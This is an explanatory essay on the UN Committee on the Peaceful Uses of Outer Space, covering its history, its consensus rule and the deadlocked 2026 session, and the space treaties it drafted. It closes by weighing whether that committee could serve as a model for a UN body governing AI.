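# The UN Space Committee and the Space Treaties as a Model for a Standing UN Body on AI

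## How the UN space committee was set up and how it decides

The United Nations General Assembly founded the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a committee of states, at the start of the space age. It meets every year in Vienna, decides without voting, and drafted the five space treaties of 1967 to 1979. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite it as a model because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed there on early rules for a new technology while they were rivals in nearly everything else.

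### Sputnik, a boycott and a two-year stalemate

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. On 13 December 1958 the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, passed resolution 1348, which created an ad hoc committee of 18 states. According to *COPUOS History*, from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the committee had to survey what international bodies were already doing in space, consider how states might organise their cooperation within the UN, and look at the legal problems that exploration might raise.

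The Soviet Union and its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia were given only three of the committee's 18 seats, and all three refused to attend its first meeting in May 1959. India and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) also stayed away, arguing that a space committee could hardly do its job without one of the two countries that had reached space.

On 12 December 1959 the Assembly tried again with Resolution 1472, which set up a permanent committee of 24. Sources disagree on who joined. The African Space Leadership Institute's *Background brief on COPUOS* says that Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary, Lebanon and Romania dropped out and Albania came in, but that would make a committee of 14. The numbers work only if all six countries joined the 18 members of the earlier committee. This also fits the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, which gives the socialist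 bloc seven of the 24 seats: the original three plus Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The bloc had more than doubled its seats but was still far from a majority.

The General Assembly created COPUOS as a *subsidiary body* through Resolution 1472, so governments did not have to ratify a treaty. COPUOS reports to the Assembly. Unlike the temporary 1958 committee, it is a *standing body*, meaning it has a continuing mandate, regular sessions and a secretariat.

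For two years the superpowers could not agree on who should hold the committee's offices or whether it should vote, and it did not meet until late November 1961, when its members' terms were about to run out. On 20 December the Assembly passed resolution 1721, which declared that international law and the UN Charter apply in outer space, asked states to report their launches for a public register, and renewed the committee with four more members: Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone. UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), a briefing for delegates, dates the members' agreement to decide by consensus to the committee's second meeting, on 19 March 1962, 27 months after resolution 1472.

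### The mandate and the yearly round

The committee's mandate is to review international cooperation in the peaceful uses of space, identify space activities the UN itself could undertake, encourage research and the exchange of information, and study legal problems. It has no power to license launches, inspect satellites or punish anyone.

Two subcommittees do most of the preparatory work. The Scientific and Technical Subcommittee deals with matters such as debris, nuclear power sources in orbit and the tracking of space objects. The Legal Subcommittee looks after the existing treaties and takes up new legal questions, at present the mining of the Moon and asteroids. Each has working groups, usually with a plan of several years, and some move very slowly. One legal working group, which meets every second year, is still collecting views on where airspace ends and outer space begins, and on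 whether that boundary needs to be defined at all.

UNOOSA, the committee's secretariat, prepares the documents and maintains the register of space objects. The committee also has many permanent observers, from the European Space Agency to the Planetary Society. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, counted 62 of them, including the Secure World Foundation, the space-policy organisation for which Martinez was writing. Observers can speak but cannot change a text. On the last day of the June 2026 session, the European Union, an observer, asked for a small correction to the way the draft report named it. Russia asked the secretariat whether an observer had the right to propose amendments at that stage. The EU did not have that right, so Ukraine and Malta, which are members, proposed the correction (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th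 meeting*, 2026, automatic transcript).

A text travels upwards through five stages in a year. UNOOSA's calendar for 2026, as planned in November 2025, ran like this:

| Planned dates | Body | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| 2–13 February | Scientific and Technical Subcommittee | Negotiates technical texts and reports to the committee |
| 13–24 April | Legal Subcommittee | Does the same for legal texts |
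| 10–19 June | Full committee | Takes up both reports and adopts its own |
| Late October to early November | Fourth Committee of the General Assembly | Debates the subject and acts on a draft resolution |
| December | General Assembly plenary | Takes the final action |

The Fourth Committee is one of the Assembly's six main committees, each of which includes every UN member. Its part in the process is usually short. In 2023, according to the United Nations' *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2023), it spent parts of three days on space and acted on the third day. The state that chairs COPUOS may introduce the draft resolution, as Egypt did in 2024. The resulting resolution does not legally bind states. A treaty text goes through the same process, and the treaty then binds only the states that choose to join it.

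### Deciding without a vote

Committees of the General Assembly ordinarily decide by a majority of those voting. In March 1962, the space committee's Austrian chair announced an understanding, reached in private talks, that members would try to reach agreement without needing to vote. The understanding did not change the rules of procedure, but the committee has followed it for more than sixty years.

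Martinez describes consensus as "100 percent agreement", which is right in that any member can block a decision but slightly overstates how much members must support it. Strict unanimity would require every member to say yes, whereas consensus requires only that no member formally objects. The chair puts a paragraph on the screen, asks for comments and, if no flag goes up, declares it adopted. A delegation that dislikes a text, but not enough to block it, can "join consensus" and put its reservations in a separate statement. Argentina sought a similar arrangement in June 2026. It had dissociated itself from the UN's 2030 development agenda, and it asked for the committee's report to include a link to national statements so that its position would be visible without anyone having to negotiate over it.

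The Soviet Union accepted this rule because its bloc, with seven or eight seats, would lose any vote that mattered. The United States could have won votes in 1962, but the resulting satellite rules would have been ones that one of the only two countries launching satellites had rejected. The rule would also protect the United States later, because its majority was not secure. Three of the four members that joined in 1961 were newly independent African states, and by 1977 the committee had 47 members, most of them outside the Western alliance.

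The rule did not guarantee agreement. When the two subcommittees first met, in May and June 1962, the scientific one reached common positions but the legal one did not. The rule also covers only the committee, so the Assembly can still vote. It did so in 1982, when it passed principles on satellite television over Western objections after COPUOS had failed to agree.

### Where weapons go

The word "peaceful" in the committee's name has never had an agreed meaning. Some states read it as "non-military" and others as "non-aggressive", which allows spy satellites and military communications. The UN avoids this dispute by dividing the work. COPUOS reports through the Fourth Committee, while the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, deals with weapons in space, as do the disarmament forums in Geneva.

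The First Committee holds its own yearly debate on the subject. In the October 2025 debate, China's ambassador criticised plans for space-based anti-missile weapons under Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, saying they made an arms race in space a real threat (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*). Such charges are routine in the First Committee, but the United States would call them out of place in COPUOS. Its delegate told the June 2025 COPUOS session that security matters should go to the disarmament forums instead, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 68th session* (2025).

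Others draw the line less firmly. At the same meeting, Ukraine named the prevention of weaponisation among the conditions for keeping space peaceful, and Spain condemned Russia's attack on Ukraine. They can raise such matters under a long-standing item on the committee's agenda, "ways and means of maintaining outer space for peaceful purposes". New Zealand took a middle course. It shared the worry about threats to the free use of space and pointed to the working group in Geneva on preventing an arms race in space. The tracking data that helps an operator avoid a collision can also help someone aim at a satellite. Because peaceful and military uses overlap in this way, the First and Fourth Committees now hold joint panels. According to United Nations press coverage, speakers at the 2024 panel called for binding rules against weapons in space. The chair of COPUOS was among the panellists.

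The division let two nuclear powers work on the rescue of astronauts and liability for falling debris without first settling anything about missiles. But it also leaves COPUOS with little say over the military competition that first made space alarming.

### The rule under strain in 2026

In March 1962 any one of the committee's 28 member states could block a decision. The membership grew to 53 in 1980, 70 in 2010 and 104 by 2025, and six more states joined in 2026, bringing it to 110. The Bahamas, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia and Uganda applied in June 2026.

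The trouble in 2026 began in February, in the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee. The United States rejected the term "developing countries", which is standard in UN space texts, and wanted to replace it with "countries in special situations". The subcommittee adopted only a procedural report. *Is COPUOS at a turning point?*, an April trade-press article reposted by the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, described the episode as a sign of how consensus strains when someone contests longstanding language. In April the Legal Subcommittee was able to finish its session by letting its chair write a summary of the discussion.

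Delegations from 84 states attended the full session in June. Its Italian chair had tried to shorten the report by leaving out national positions and keeping only common themes, but the draft still ran to a main document and 19 addenda, and delegates had to approve it paragraph by paragraph. On the last afternoon, 18 June, they spent time debating whether the committee had "noted" or "reaffirmed" a point that, the American delegate remarked, everyone seemed to agree on. With about an hour left, the Slovenian vice-chair proposed approving only the procedural paragraphs and the decisions and leaving the summaries of debate for later. Russia complained repeatedly about the speed, but the delegates approved both sets of paragraphs in little more than an hour. They approved the last ones in English only, because the interpreters' time had run out.

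The summaries were the remaining issue, and the chair offered to write them on his own responsibility, under the wording that the Legal Subcommittee had accepted in April. China supported him, provided that this set no precedent and that the summary recorded disputes as well as agreements. Egypt also supported him but regretted that the report no longer mentioned developing countries, and South Africa sided with Egypt. The United States would not join consensus on the wording. Martinez reports that the committee could not adopt its report.

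It also ended without an agenda or schedule of work for 2027. The United States had said it could not agree to the schedule, and Russia wanted to carry over the 2026 agenda. The members left it to Italy to hold consultations aimed at reaching agreement at the General Assembly in October 2026. Martinez wrote his account in July, so it does not cover whether the committee now has a programme for 2027.

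The consensus rule may not explain all of this, because the UN is also short of cash. A number of member states pay their dues late or not at all, and the shortage damaged the work in Vienna. The June session lost one of its eight days. UNOOSA's calendar gave the Legal Subcommittee ten working days, but it met on only six, according to the dates in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). Speakers in June had three or four minutes each. Some documents were not available in all six official languages until the final afternoon, and more of the bargaining moved into informal talks held in English. The chair cited lack of time when he proposed to write the summaries himself.

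More time might have got the summaries onto the screen, but it is less likely to have got them adopted. The dispute over "developing countries" was already four months old, and several substitute phrases had failed. The American objections to the chair's wording and the 2027 schedule were policy positions, and another day of interpretation would not obviously have changed them. A thin report was not new either, since the Legal Subcommittee had issued only a procedural one in 2024. Under majority voting, the report would probably have passed even without the extra day. The shortage of money made the session hurried and less fair to delegations that do not work in English, but it was the consensus rule that allowed one objection to block the fallback.

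Other failures in the same session support critics of consensus. A working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities could not agree on its own work plan. An expert group could not agree on recommendations for carrying out guidelines that the committee had adopted in 2019. The session also reached no decision on a proposed UN space conference in 2027, although the proposal had wide support. Martinez, who defends the consensus rule, concedes that a larger membership slows agreement and that members have to water down the substance to reach it.

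The defence of consensus is that agreements reached this way tend to last, because no government can say that others imposed them. The 2019 guidelines, for example, are voluntary, but every member at the time accepted them, and in 2026 China submitted a report on how it was carrying them out. A majority vote could have produced stricter guidelines, but the states with the most satellites could then have ignored them. Consensus also gives small states a formal veto that they have in few other places, which may be part of why they keep applying to join.

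The events of 2026 are less comforting on that last point. Every member has the same veto on paper, but a small country that blocks a text alone will come under pressure that a large one can ignore. In this case, the most powerful member's objection removed words that many of the poorer members wanted to keep. The governments of those poorer members have not turned against the consensus rule. According to Martinez, member states remain firm on keeping both consensus and all six languages, and the reforms under discussion would shorten reports, cut agenda items and have more technical work done between sessions. In June, one delegation proposed going further by limiting the main report to decisions that states were ready to act on and moving the arguments over language to a separate document.

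## How the committee produced the space treaties, and why it stopped

COPUOS negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which sets the basic principles for what states may do in space, under the same consensus rule that left it without an agreed report in 2026. Its Legal Subcommittee spent less than five weeks in formal meetings on the treaty, between July and September 1966. Much of the content was three years old by then, and the two space powers settled the hardest points between themselves.

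### The declaration of 1963

The subcommittee discussed general principles in 1962 and 1963, and on 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles. Under the declaration, every state is free to explore and use space, no state can claim any of it, and governments are responsible for what their companies do there. Two months earlier the Assembly had passed resolution 1884, which called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Neither text was legally binding, but Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, treated the declaration as evidence of customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe they are bound by them. Both men were NASA lawyers, and their account of the negotiation is detailed but written from the American side.

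The subcommittee then turned to two narrower subjects, the rescue of astronauts and liability for damage. Its 1965 session made little progress. Gaither (1965), in *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, attributed this to Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War.

A year later, while the war continued, the same 28 states agreed on a much broader treaty under the same rule. In the meantime, a Soviet probe had made the first soft landing on the Moon, an American one had followed within months, and both governments expected to send people. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, State Department officials worried that astronauts might reach the Moon before any treaty ruled out territorial claims.

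### The negotiation of 1966

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a similar proposal on 30 May, and on 16 June both governments submitted full drafts. The Americans sent theirs to the chair of COPUOS, while the Soviets sent theirs to the Secretary-General and wanted to wait for the General Assembly in the autumn. A day later, however, the Soviets told American diplomats that the subcommittee could start at once. The two governments then agreed to start on 12 July, the date the Americans wanted, in Geneva, the Soviets' choice.

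The drafts overlapped heavily because both borrowed from the 1963 declaration and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, later said the two sides started out in 80 percent agreement.

In Geneva the subcommittee worked through the drafts article by article. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico preferred the Soviet scope, and the United States accepted it. The Soviet preamble said that space activities should benefit all peoples "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". Brazil and other developing countries got this moved into Article I, where it became part of the binding text, though they failed to get a ban on conventional weapons in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) therefore go too far when they write,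 in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, that the process wholly shut out developing nations.

By 4 August a working group had accepted eight articles and most of Article IV, on weapons. The main remaining obstacle, which was unexpected, was a dispute over satellite-tracking stations. The Soviet Union wanted any country that let one state build a station on its territory to offer the same to every other party. This would have opened countries that hosted American stations to Soviet ones. When the subcommittee met again in New York on 12 September, the United States and twelve other states opposed the idea. The Soviet bloc refused to finalize the remaining articles until this one was settled, and the session ended four days later without a treaty.

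The two governments broke the deadlock outside the subcommittee. On 22 September the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned the Soviets that if they insisted on their demand over tracking stations, the two countries might be the only ones to sign. The Soviets eventually accepted a duty merely to "consider" requests for the stations. In return, the Americans agreed that visits to another country's Moon base would require advance notice and take place "on a basis of reciprocity". The Americans also accepted a ban on military "installations" on the Moon, and the Soviets stopped trying to ban military equipment there.

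Other states stayed involved at this stage. The talks included countries that hosted American tracking stations. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty records that the subcommittee, under its Polish chair Manfred Lachs, was still working on the text on 30 November. President Johnson announced agreement on 8 December, and the General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously on 19 December. Sixty states signed it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October.

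The superpowers chose when to begin and made the final trade. In between, the subcommittee did most of the drafting and gave other countries a place to resist the tracking proposal before it became law. Kolosov (1997) credited American and Soviet collaboration with making the treaty a reality, and in 1978 the Space Studies Institute likewise stressed the two powers' willingness. The 1965 session supports their view. The committee had the same members and rule that year, but it made no progress while one of the two powers was unwilling. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the committee for AI.

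### What the treaty requires

Article I says that states shall explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Some developing countries hoped for a share of the proceeds, but the article does not say what anyone must share. Before the US Senate approved the treaty, its foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the United States could still decide how to share the benefits of its own space activities.

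Article II prohibits any state from appropriating the Moon or any other part of space, whether by claiming, using or occupying it. The delegates agreed on this in a few minutes. Article I leaves states free to use space, and the French delegate had named mining as a possible "use" of the Moon, but the delegates did not say whether someone who extracts minerals there can own and sell them.

Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. The article covers companies as "non-governmental entities", wording that the American delegate proposed, although Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) says that the treaty does not mention private actors. The obvious example of such an entity in 1966 was the Communications Satellite Corporation, an American company that federal agencies regulated.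 Governments now license private launches and satellites because of this article.

Under Article VII, a state is liable to other parties to the treaty for damage caused by an object that it launches or pays to have launched, or that someone launches from its territory. If a private satellite crashes into another country, the victim's government can therefore claim compensation from a launching state instead of pursuing the company. India asked whether "internationally liable" meant liable even without fault. The delegates left the question to a later treaty.

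Both drafts had included an article on settling disputes. The Americans wanted to use the International Court of Justice and the Soviets wanted only consultations. Neither side pressed the matter, so the treaty has no such article.

### Weapons and the meaning of "peaceful"

The first paragraph of Article IV applies to all of space. It bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

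| Activity | In orbit | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Placing weapons of mass destruction | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing conventional weapons | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scientific research by military personnel | Not forbidden | Expressly allowed |

The ban therefore does not cover spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, or missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. The International Trade Centre, a UN trade agency that publishes treaty summaries, notes that carrying weapons through space remains lawful.

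The Soviet Union tested this limit two days before the signing ceremony, when it successfully launched a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had gone all the way round the Earth. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said later that year that such a weapon did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed, but the Johnson administration did not accuse the Soviets of a breach.

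India, Iran, Austria, Japan, Brazil and Mexico questioned why the words "exclusively for peaceful purposes" did not extend to orbit. Both superpowers already had military satellites there, and the Soviet delegate said that the question would have to wait until after the treaty. Dembling and Arons concluded that military activity in orbit was lawful if it was non-aggressive, because Article III applies the UN Charter to space. Some governments still want a stricter rule. COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025) records that some delegations said space must never hold weapons of any kind. They cited the two resolutions of 1963 in support, but neither those resolutions nor the treaty goes that far.

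The treaty also creates no body to inspect objects in orbit. Article XII lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon, but not satellites. American senators asked in 1967 whether the United States could inspect Soviet satellites for nuclear weapons and were told it could not. Cyrus Vance, speaking for the administration, conceded that the Soviets could put a few bombs into orbit unnoticed but argued that so few would not be a serious threat. Missiles based on land or in submarines were cheaper and more effective.

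Critics then and since have concluded that the two powers gave up only what neither wanted. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. He was largely right about its immediate military effect, but the ban did rule out an option that people in both countries had considered. Parts of the US Air Force had been pressing for weapons in space, and the Soviets were building a partly orbital one.

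### The later treaties and the failure of the Moon Agreement

COPUOS produced four more treaties over the next twelve years. The first three filled in details that the Outer Space Treaty had left open. The table gives the number of parties to each treaty at the start of 2025, from UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

| Treaty | Subject | Parties |
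|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Basic principles | 116 |
| Rescue Agreement (1968) | Helping astronauts in distress; returning them and space objects | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | Compensation for damage | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | Recording launched objects | 76 |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Use of the Moon and its resources | 17 |

Malaysia joined the Outer Space Treaty and the Registration Convention later in 2025. Barentine and Venkatesan put the number of parties to the Outer Space Treaty at 118 in 2026.

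The Liability Convention answered India's question by making a state pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault, while requiring the victim to prove fault for damage in space. Sandler argues that proving fault is almost impossible without an agreed standard of care for satellite operators, so the convention does little to discourage states from creating debris.

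COPUOS approved the Moon Agreement by consensus and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, but the main space powers declined to join it. The agreement calls the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promise to set up an international system for managing mining when mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries. The United States and the Soviet Union maintained that they had a right to exploit those resources.

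The Moon Agreement was a bad deal for a country able to reach the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty already gave such a country free access, and joining the new agreement meant accepting limits on mining that other states would help to write later. The Outer Space Treaty had asked each superpower to give something up if its rival did the same, but the Moon Agreement asked them to share possible profits with countries that had no space programme. Joining the committee's consensus on the text also did not oblige a country to ratify it.

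### Declarations and guidelines

After 1979 the committee produced only principles and guidelines, which do not bind states. The first set dealt with satellite television, which had been in dispute since at least 1966, when the United Arab Republic proposed banning hostile propaganda by satellite. Many governments later wanted a veto over foreign broadcasts into their territory, while Western governments defended the free flow of information. The Assembly adopted the principles in 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under the principles, a state should begin a broadcasting service aimed at another country only after consulting it and reaching an agreement. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, which were among the countries best placed to run such services, voted against the resolution and were not bound by it.

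The Assembly adopted later principles on observing the Earth from space (1986) and nuclear power sources (1992) without a vote. COPUOS then moved on to more technical texts. In its 2007 guidelines on space debris, it asked states to limit what their spacecraft shed, avoid deliberately destroying satellites, and clear crowded orbits once a mission ends. Its 21 sustainability guidelines of 2019 cover daily operations in more detail. Martinez singles out one on sharing operators' contact details and another on checking for possible collisions throughout a controlled flight.

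Governments apply these texts unevenly. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying with the 2019 guidelines and do not treat them as an obligation. But a government can give a guideline legal force at home. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, held in April 2026, Malaysia said its licensing and accident-investigation bodies keep its space activities in line with both the debris and the sustainability guidelines. These bodies work under a law fully in force since January 2025.

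### Why treaty-making stopped

Martinez is probably right that the committee's growth has weakened its agreements, but the dates do not fit well with size as the main cause. COPUOS already had 47 members when it agreed on the Moon Agreement, and the trouble came later, at ratification. The committee was far larger in 2019, when it adopted the sustainability guidelines. Growth seems to have made agreements vaguer and slower to reach, but not impossible.

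Sandler puts more weight on diverging interests. Some states want rights over space resources and others want a share of the proceeds. Some want arms control, while others care more about safety zones around lunar bases. A new treaty would have to satisfy all of them in one bargain. States disagreed in 1966 too, but they could leave out the worst disputes and still agree on enough for a treaty. Those disputes make up most of what is still unresolved today.

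Commercial interest in space resources has made those disputes harder to settle. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they recover from space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to buy lunar soil from several companies, including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. Governments that have promised companies such rights have a reason to avoid a treaty that might take those rights away. These laws came more than thirty years after the last treaty, so they don't explain how the deadlock began, but they help explain why it has lasted.

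The positions of the leading powers explain more of why the committee stopped producing treaties. China and Russia have proposed treaties on weapons in space, but the United States told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026: "We do not need further legally binding agreements". It was willing to discuss non-binding principles and guidance. Because COPUOS decides by consensus, the United States can block a new treaty there. In 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty and wanted similar terms.

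### Recent assessments

The American delegation called the existing legal framework "effective". At the same meeting, Greece said that governance needed further development and suggested that the body managing mining on the international seabed could be one model for space resources.

Sandler's view is in between. He considers the space treaties the only rules that spacefaring nations observe consistently, but sees no realistic way to amend them or add to them. He proposes that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty meet regularly, so that they could agree on what its terms mean without national parliaments having to ratify an amendment. The parties would still have to agree on the contested terms, and mining is one of the subjects they disagree on most.

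The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan call the treaty a weak legal instrument because it lacks enforcement and a way to settle disputes, but they still consider it the best option available. They also raise the possibility that major powers have already put nuclear weapons in orbit, but offer no evidence and call the idea speculative.

Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 18 COPUOS members that had not joined the Outer Space Treaty. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, many lawyers regard the treaty's core rules as customary law that binds every state, so this may matter less than it appears to. Martinez reports that UNOOSA has lost staff and money while launches have multiplied, and is struggling to keep the Registration Convention's register of space objects up to date.

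Some of the work on new rules has moved outside the committee. By April 2026, 61 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for lunar exploration led by the United States. The accords treat mining as compatible with the ban on national appropriation. Within COPUOS, a working group is drafting its own principles on space resources, which would also be non-binding. It hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the UN transcript of a later meeting in the April session.

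## Proposals to use the space model for AI, and the objections

Writers who recommend the space model for AI usually mean the Outer Space Treaty and seldom mention the committee that drafted it. The most developed case comes from Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind. She set it out in a short essay in 2020 and expanded it in her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*.

### Harding's argument

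Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, argues that rivalry between the United States and China need not rule out an agreement on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, when she considers the world to have been at least as dangerous as it was in 2020. They also signed it early enough that rules were in place before the first astronauts landed on the Moon. She argues that they managed this by keeping the text short and not trying to foresee every problem. She traces this to political leadership, above all President Kennedy's promise to put a man on the Moon, which pushed governments to make policy for a technology that barely existed.

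The history supports some of this. The rivals did agree, but only once both wanted a treaty. The rules for the Moon came before anyone had been there, but by the time there were rules for orbit, both powers already had military satellites in it. Keeping the text short helped the negotiators finish, but it left the ownership of lunar minerals unsettled.

Harding concedes that the treaty will probably not last as a framework. She writes that it cannot deal with space debris or with American and British plans for military operations in space, and that it does not account for private companies such as SpaceX. She concedes too much on companies, because Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Her point about debris is fair, since COPUOS has only voluntary guidelines on it.

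Quartz, a business news site, asked Zia Khan, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology, about the essay. Khan expected any first set of AI rules to be partly wrong or soon out of date, and wanted a rule-making body that could adjust them. This is an argument for adding a standing committee to the treaty, an idea Harding's essay does not discuss. COPUOS filled that role fairly well until the Moon Agreement. Khan also pointed out that businesses were already using algorithms everywhere, while rockets in the 1960s were rare. That objection is stronger now, because far more people and companies use AI than when Harding wrote.

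Harding's book draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, she rejects the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore and former principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, reviewed the book at length in *Silicon Sovereigns*. He agrees with Harding that the public should have more say over AI but finds her examples curious choices, since private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk dominates the American programme. He also thinks she exaggerates when she calls AI, like space in its day, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", because some law already applied to both.

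Chesterman's most damaging criticism concerns leadership. He sees a "great man" view of history in the book, which credits the space treaty largely to three American presidents. The treaty also needed Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union gave way over tracking stations in 1966. Harding writes that the United States now has the technological power to lead but neither the political will nor the capacity to do so for the world's benefit. If leadership made the treaty possible, then by her account an essential condition was missing in 2024. She hopes that the United States will take a second chance to lead, but Chesterman, writing early in Donald Trump's second term, saw little prospect of it.

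### Who cites the committee itself

Proposals that name COPUOS are hard to find, but *Space AI* (2025), a paper on the use of AI in space, suggests expanding the committee's mandate to cover that use. It argues that if great-power rivals could agree on AI in space, their agreement could serve as a template for governing AI elsewhere. The proposal is modest, since it would give an existing committee one more subject rather than create a similar committee for AI in general.

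The better-known surveys of institutions focus on other precedents. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Its discussion of them mentions the Outer Space Treaty once, as an example of setting norms, and cites Harding. It does not mention COPUOS, even among the precedents that the reviewers thought others had neglected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars have drawn on, including the civil aviation and climate bodies, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and arms control agreements.

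The UN's own advisers made similar choices. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, closed with a comparison of past institutions that drew lessons from nuclear inspection, aviation, shipping, finance, climate science and chemical weapons but did not mention the UN space committee, COPUOS. The body's members thought choosing a single model mattered less than deciding which functions AI governance needs.

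*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft draws mainly on nuclear and other arms control, and neither its articles nor its notes name COPUOS or the Outer Space Treaty. COPUOS decides by consensus, whereas the draft's proposed agency could change a technical limit without it. The agency's 15-member council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote.

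The neglect of COPUOS is understandable. Most people who propose an AI institution want it to inspect, assess scientific evidence or set technical standards, and COPUOS has no inspectors or independent scientific panel. Governments use it to negotiate principles, and many proposals would leave that to an existing forum such as the G20.

### The four usual models

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) examined four popular models for governing AI in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a paper for the United Nations University. Foundation models are large AI systems that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

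| Model | What it does | Its attraction for AI | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | A proven system of inspection | No agreed standards to inspect against |
| CERN | Pools money and equipment for physics research | Shared research and benefits | It does not govern anything, and competing firms have little reason to join |
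| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards that states enforce at home | Legal authority that respects sovereignty | A new standard takes about two years |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses climate science for governments | Expert agreement, at about $6 million a year | Governments can ignore its findings |

They judged the climate panel the most promising first step. But they advised the UN to build norms and consensus instead of attempting technical regulation, because it lacks the expertise and speed to regulate and has no authority over private developers. They wanted it to give weaker countries more of a voice and to develop shared practices that governments could later write into agreements. This is close to what COPUOS does, and to how the 1963 declaration became the 1967 treaty.

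Hausenloy and Dennis cite the Outer Space Treaty as evidence that the UN can set lasting norms. They credit it with "non-armament norms in space", which is a slight overstatement because the treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. They also want the UN to scrutinise companies' safety plans, which goes well beyond anything COPUOS does with satellite operators.

Their comparison leaves out how these bodies make decisions, which matters to anyone thinking of copying COPUOS. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) explains that ICAO's council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that disagrees can notify the organisation that its practice will differ. The IAEA's board usually works by consensus but can vote. Both arrangements keep the support of most members without letting a single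 member block a decision, as it can in COPUOS.

### "Peaceful uses" of AI

Some proposals borrow the phrase "peaceful uses", usually from nuclear energy rather than from the space committee's name. Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, has proposed an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the UN, modelled on the IAEA, that would promote peaceful uses of AI and supervise the technology worldwide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also took the IAEA as his model in 2023, when he suggested a body to monitor and verify that countries use AI for peaceful purposes. According to Devex's *Biden administration douses U.N.'s AI governance aspirations*, the advisory body considered his idea premature. Its final report still listed cooperation on peaceful uses among the possible tasks of a future agency.

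At the IAEA, "peaceful uses" is part of a bargain in which states get help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and in return accept checks that they are not making weapons. COPUOS offers no such exchange, and its members have never agreed what "peaceful" means. An AI committee that adopted the word without the inspections would inherit this dispute. The dispute would probably be worse for AI, because the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or an army, and nobody could tell from the model which one it was serving.

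### Companies and capable states

Governments ran nearly all space activity in 1966, but companies build the leading AI systems. Chesterman notes that Stanford University's AI Index counted dozens of significant models for 2022, and that industry released all but three of them. Hausenloy and Dennis object that a committee of states excludes the people who control the technology.

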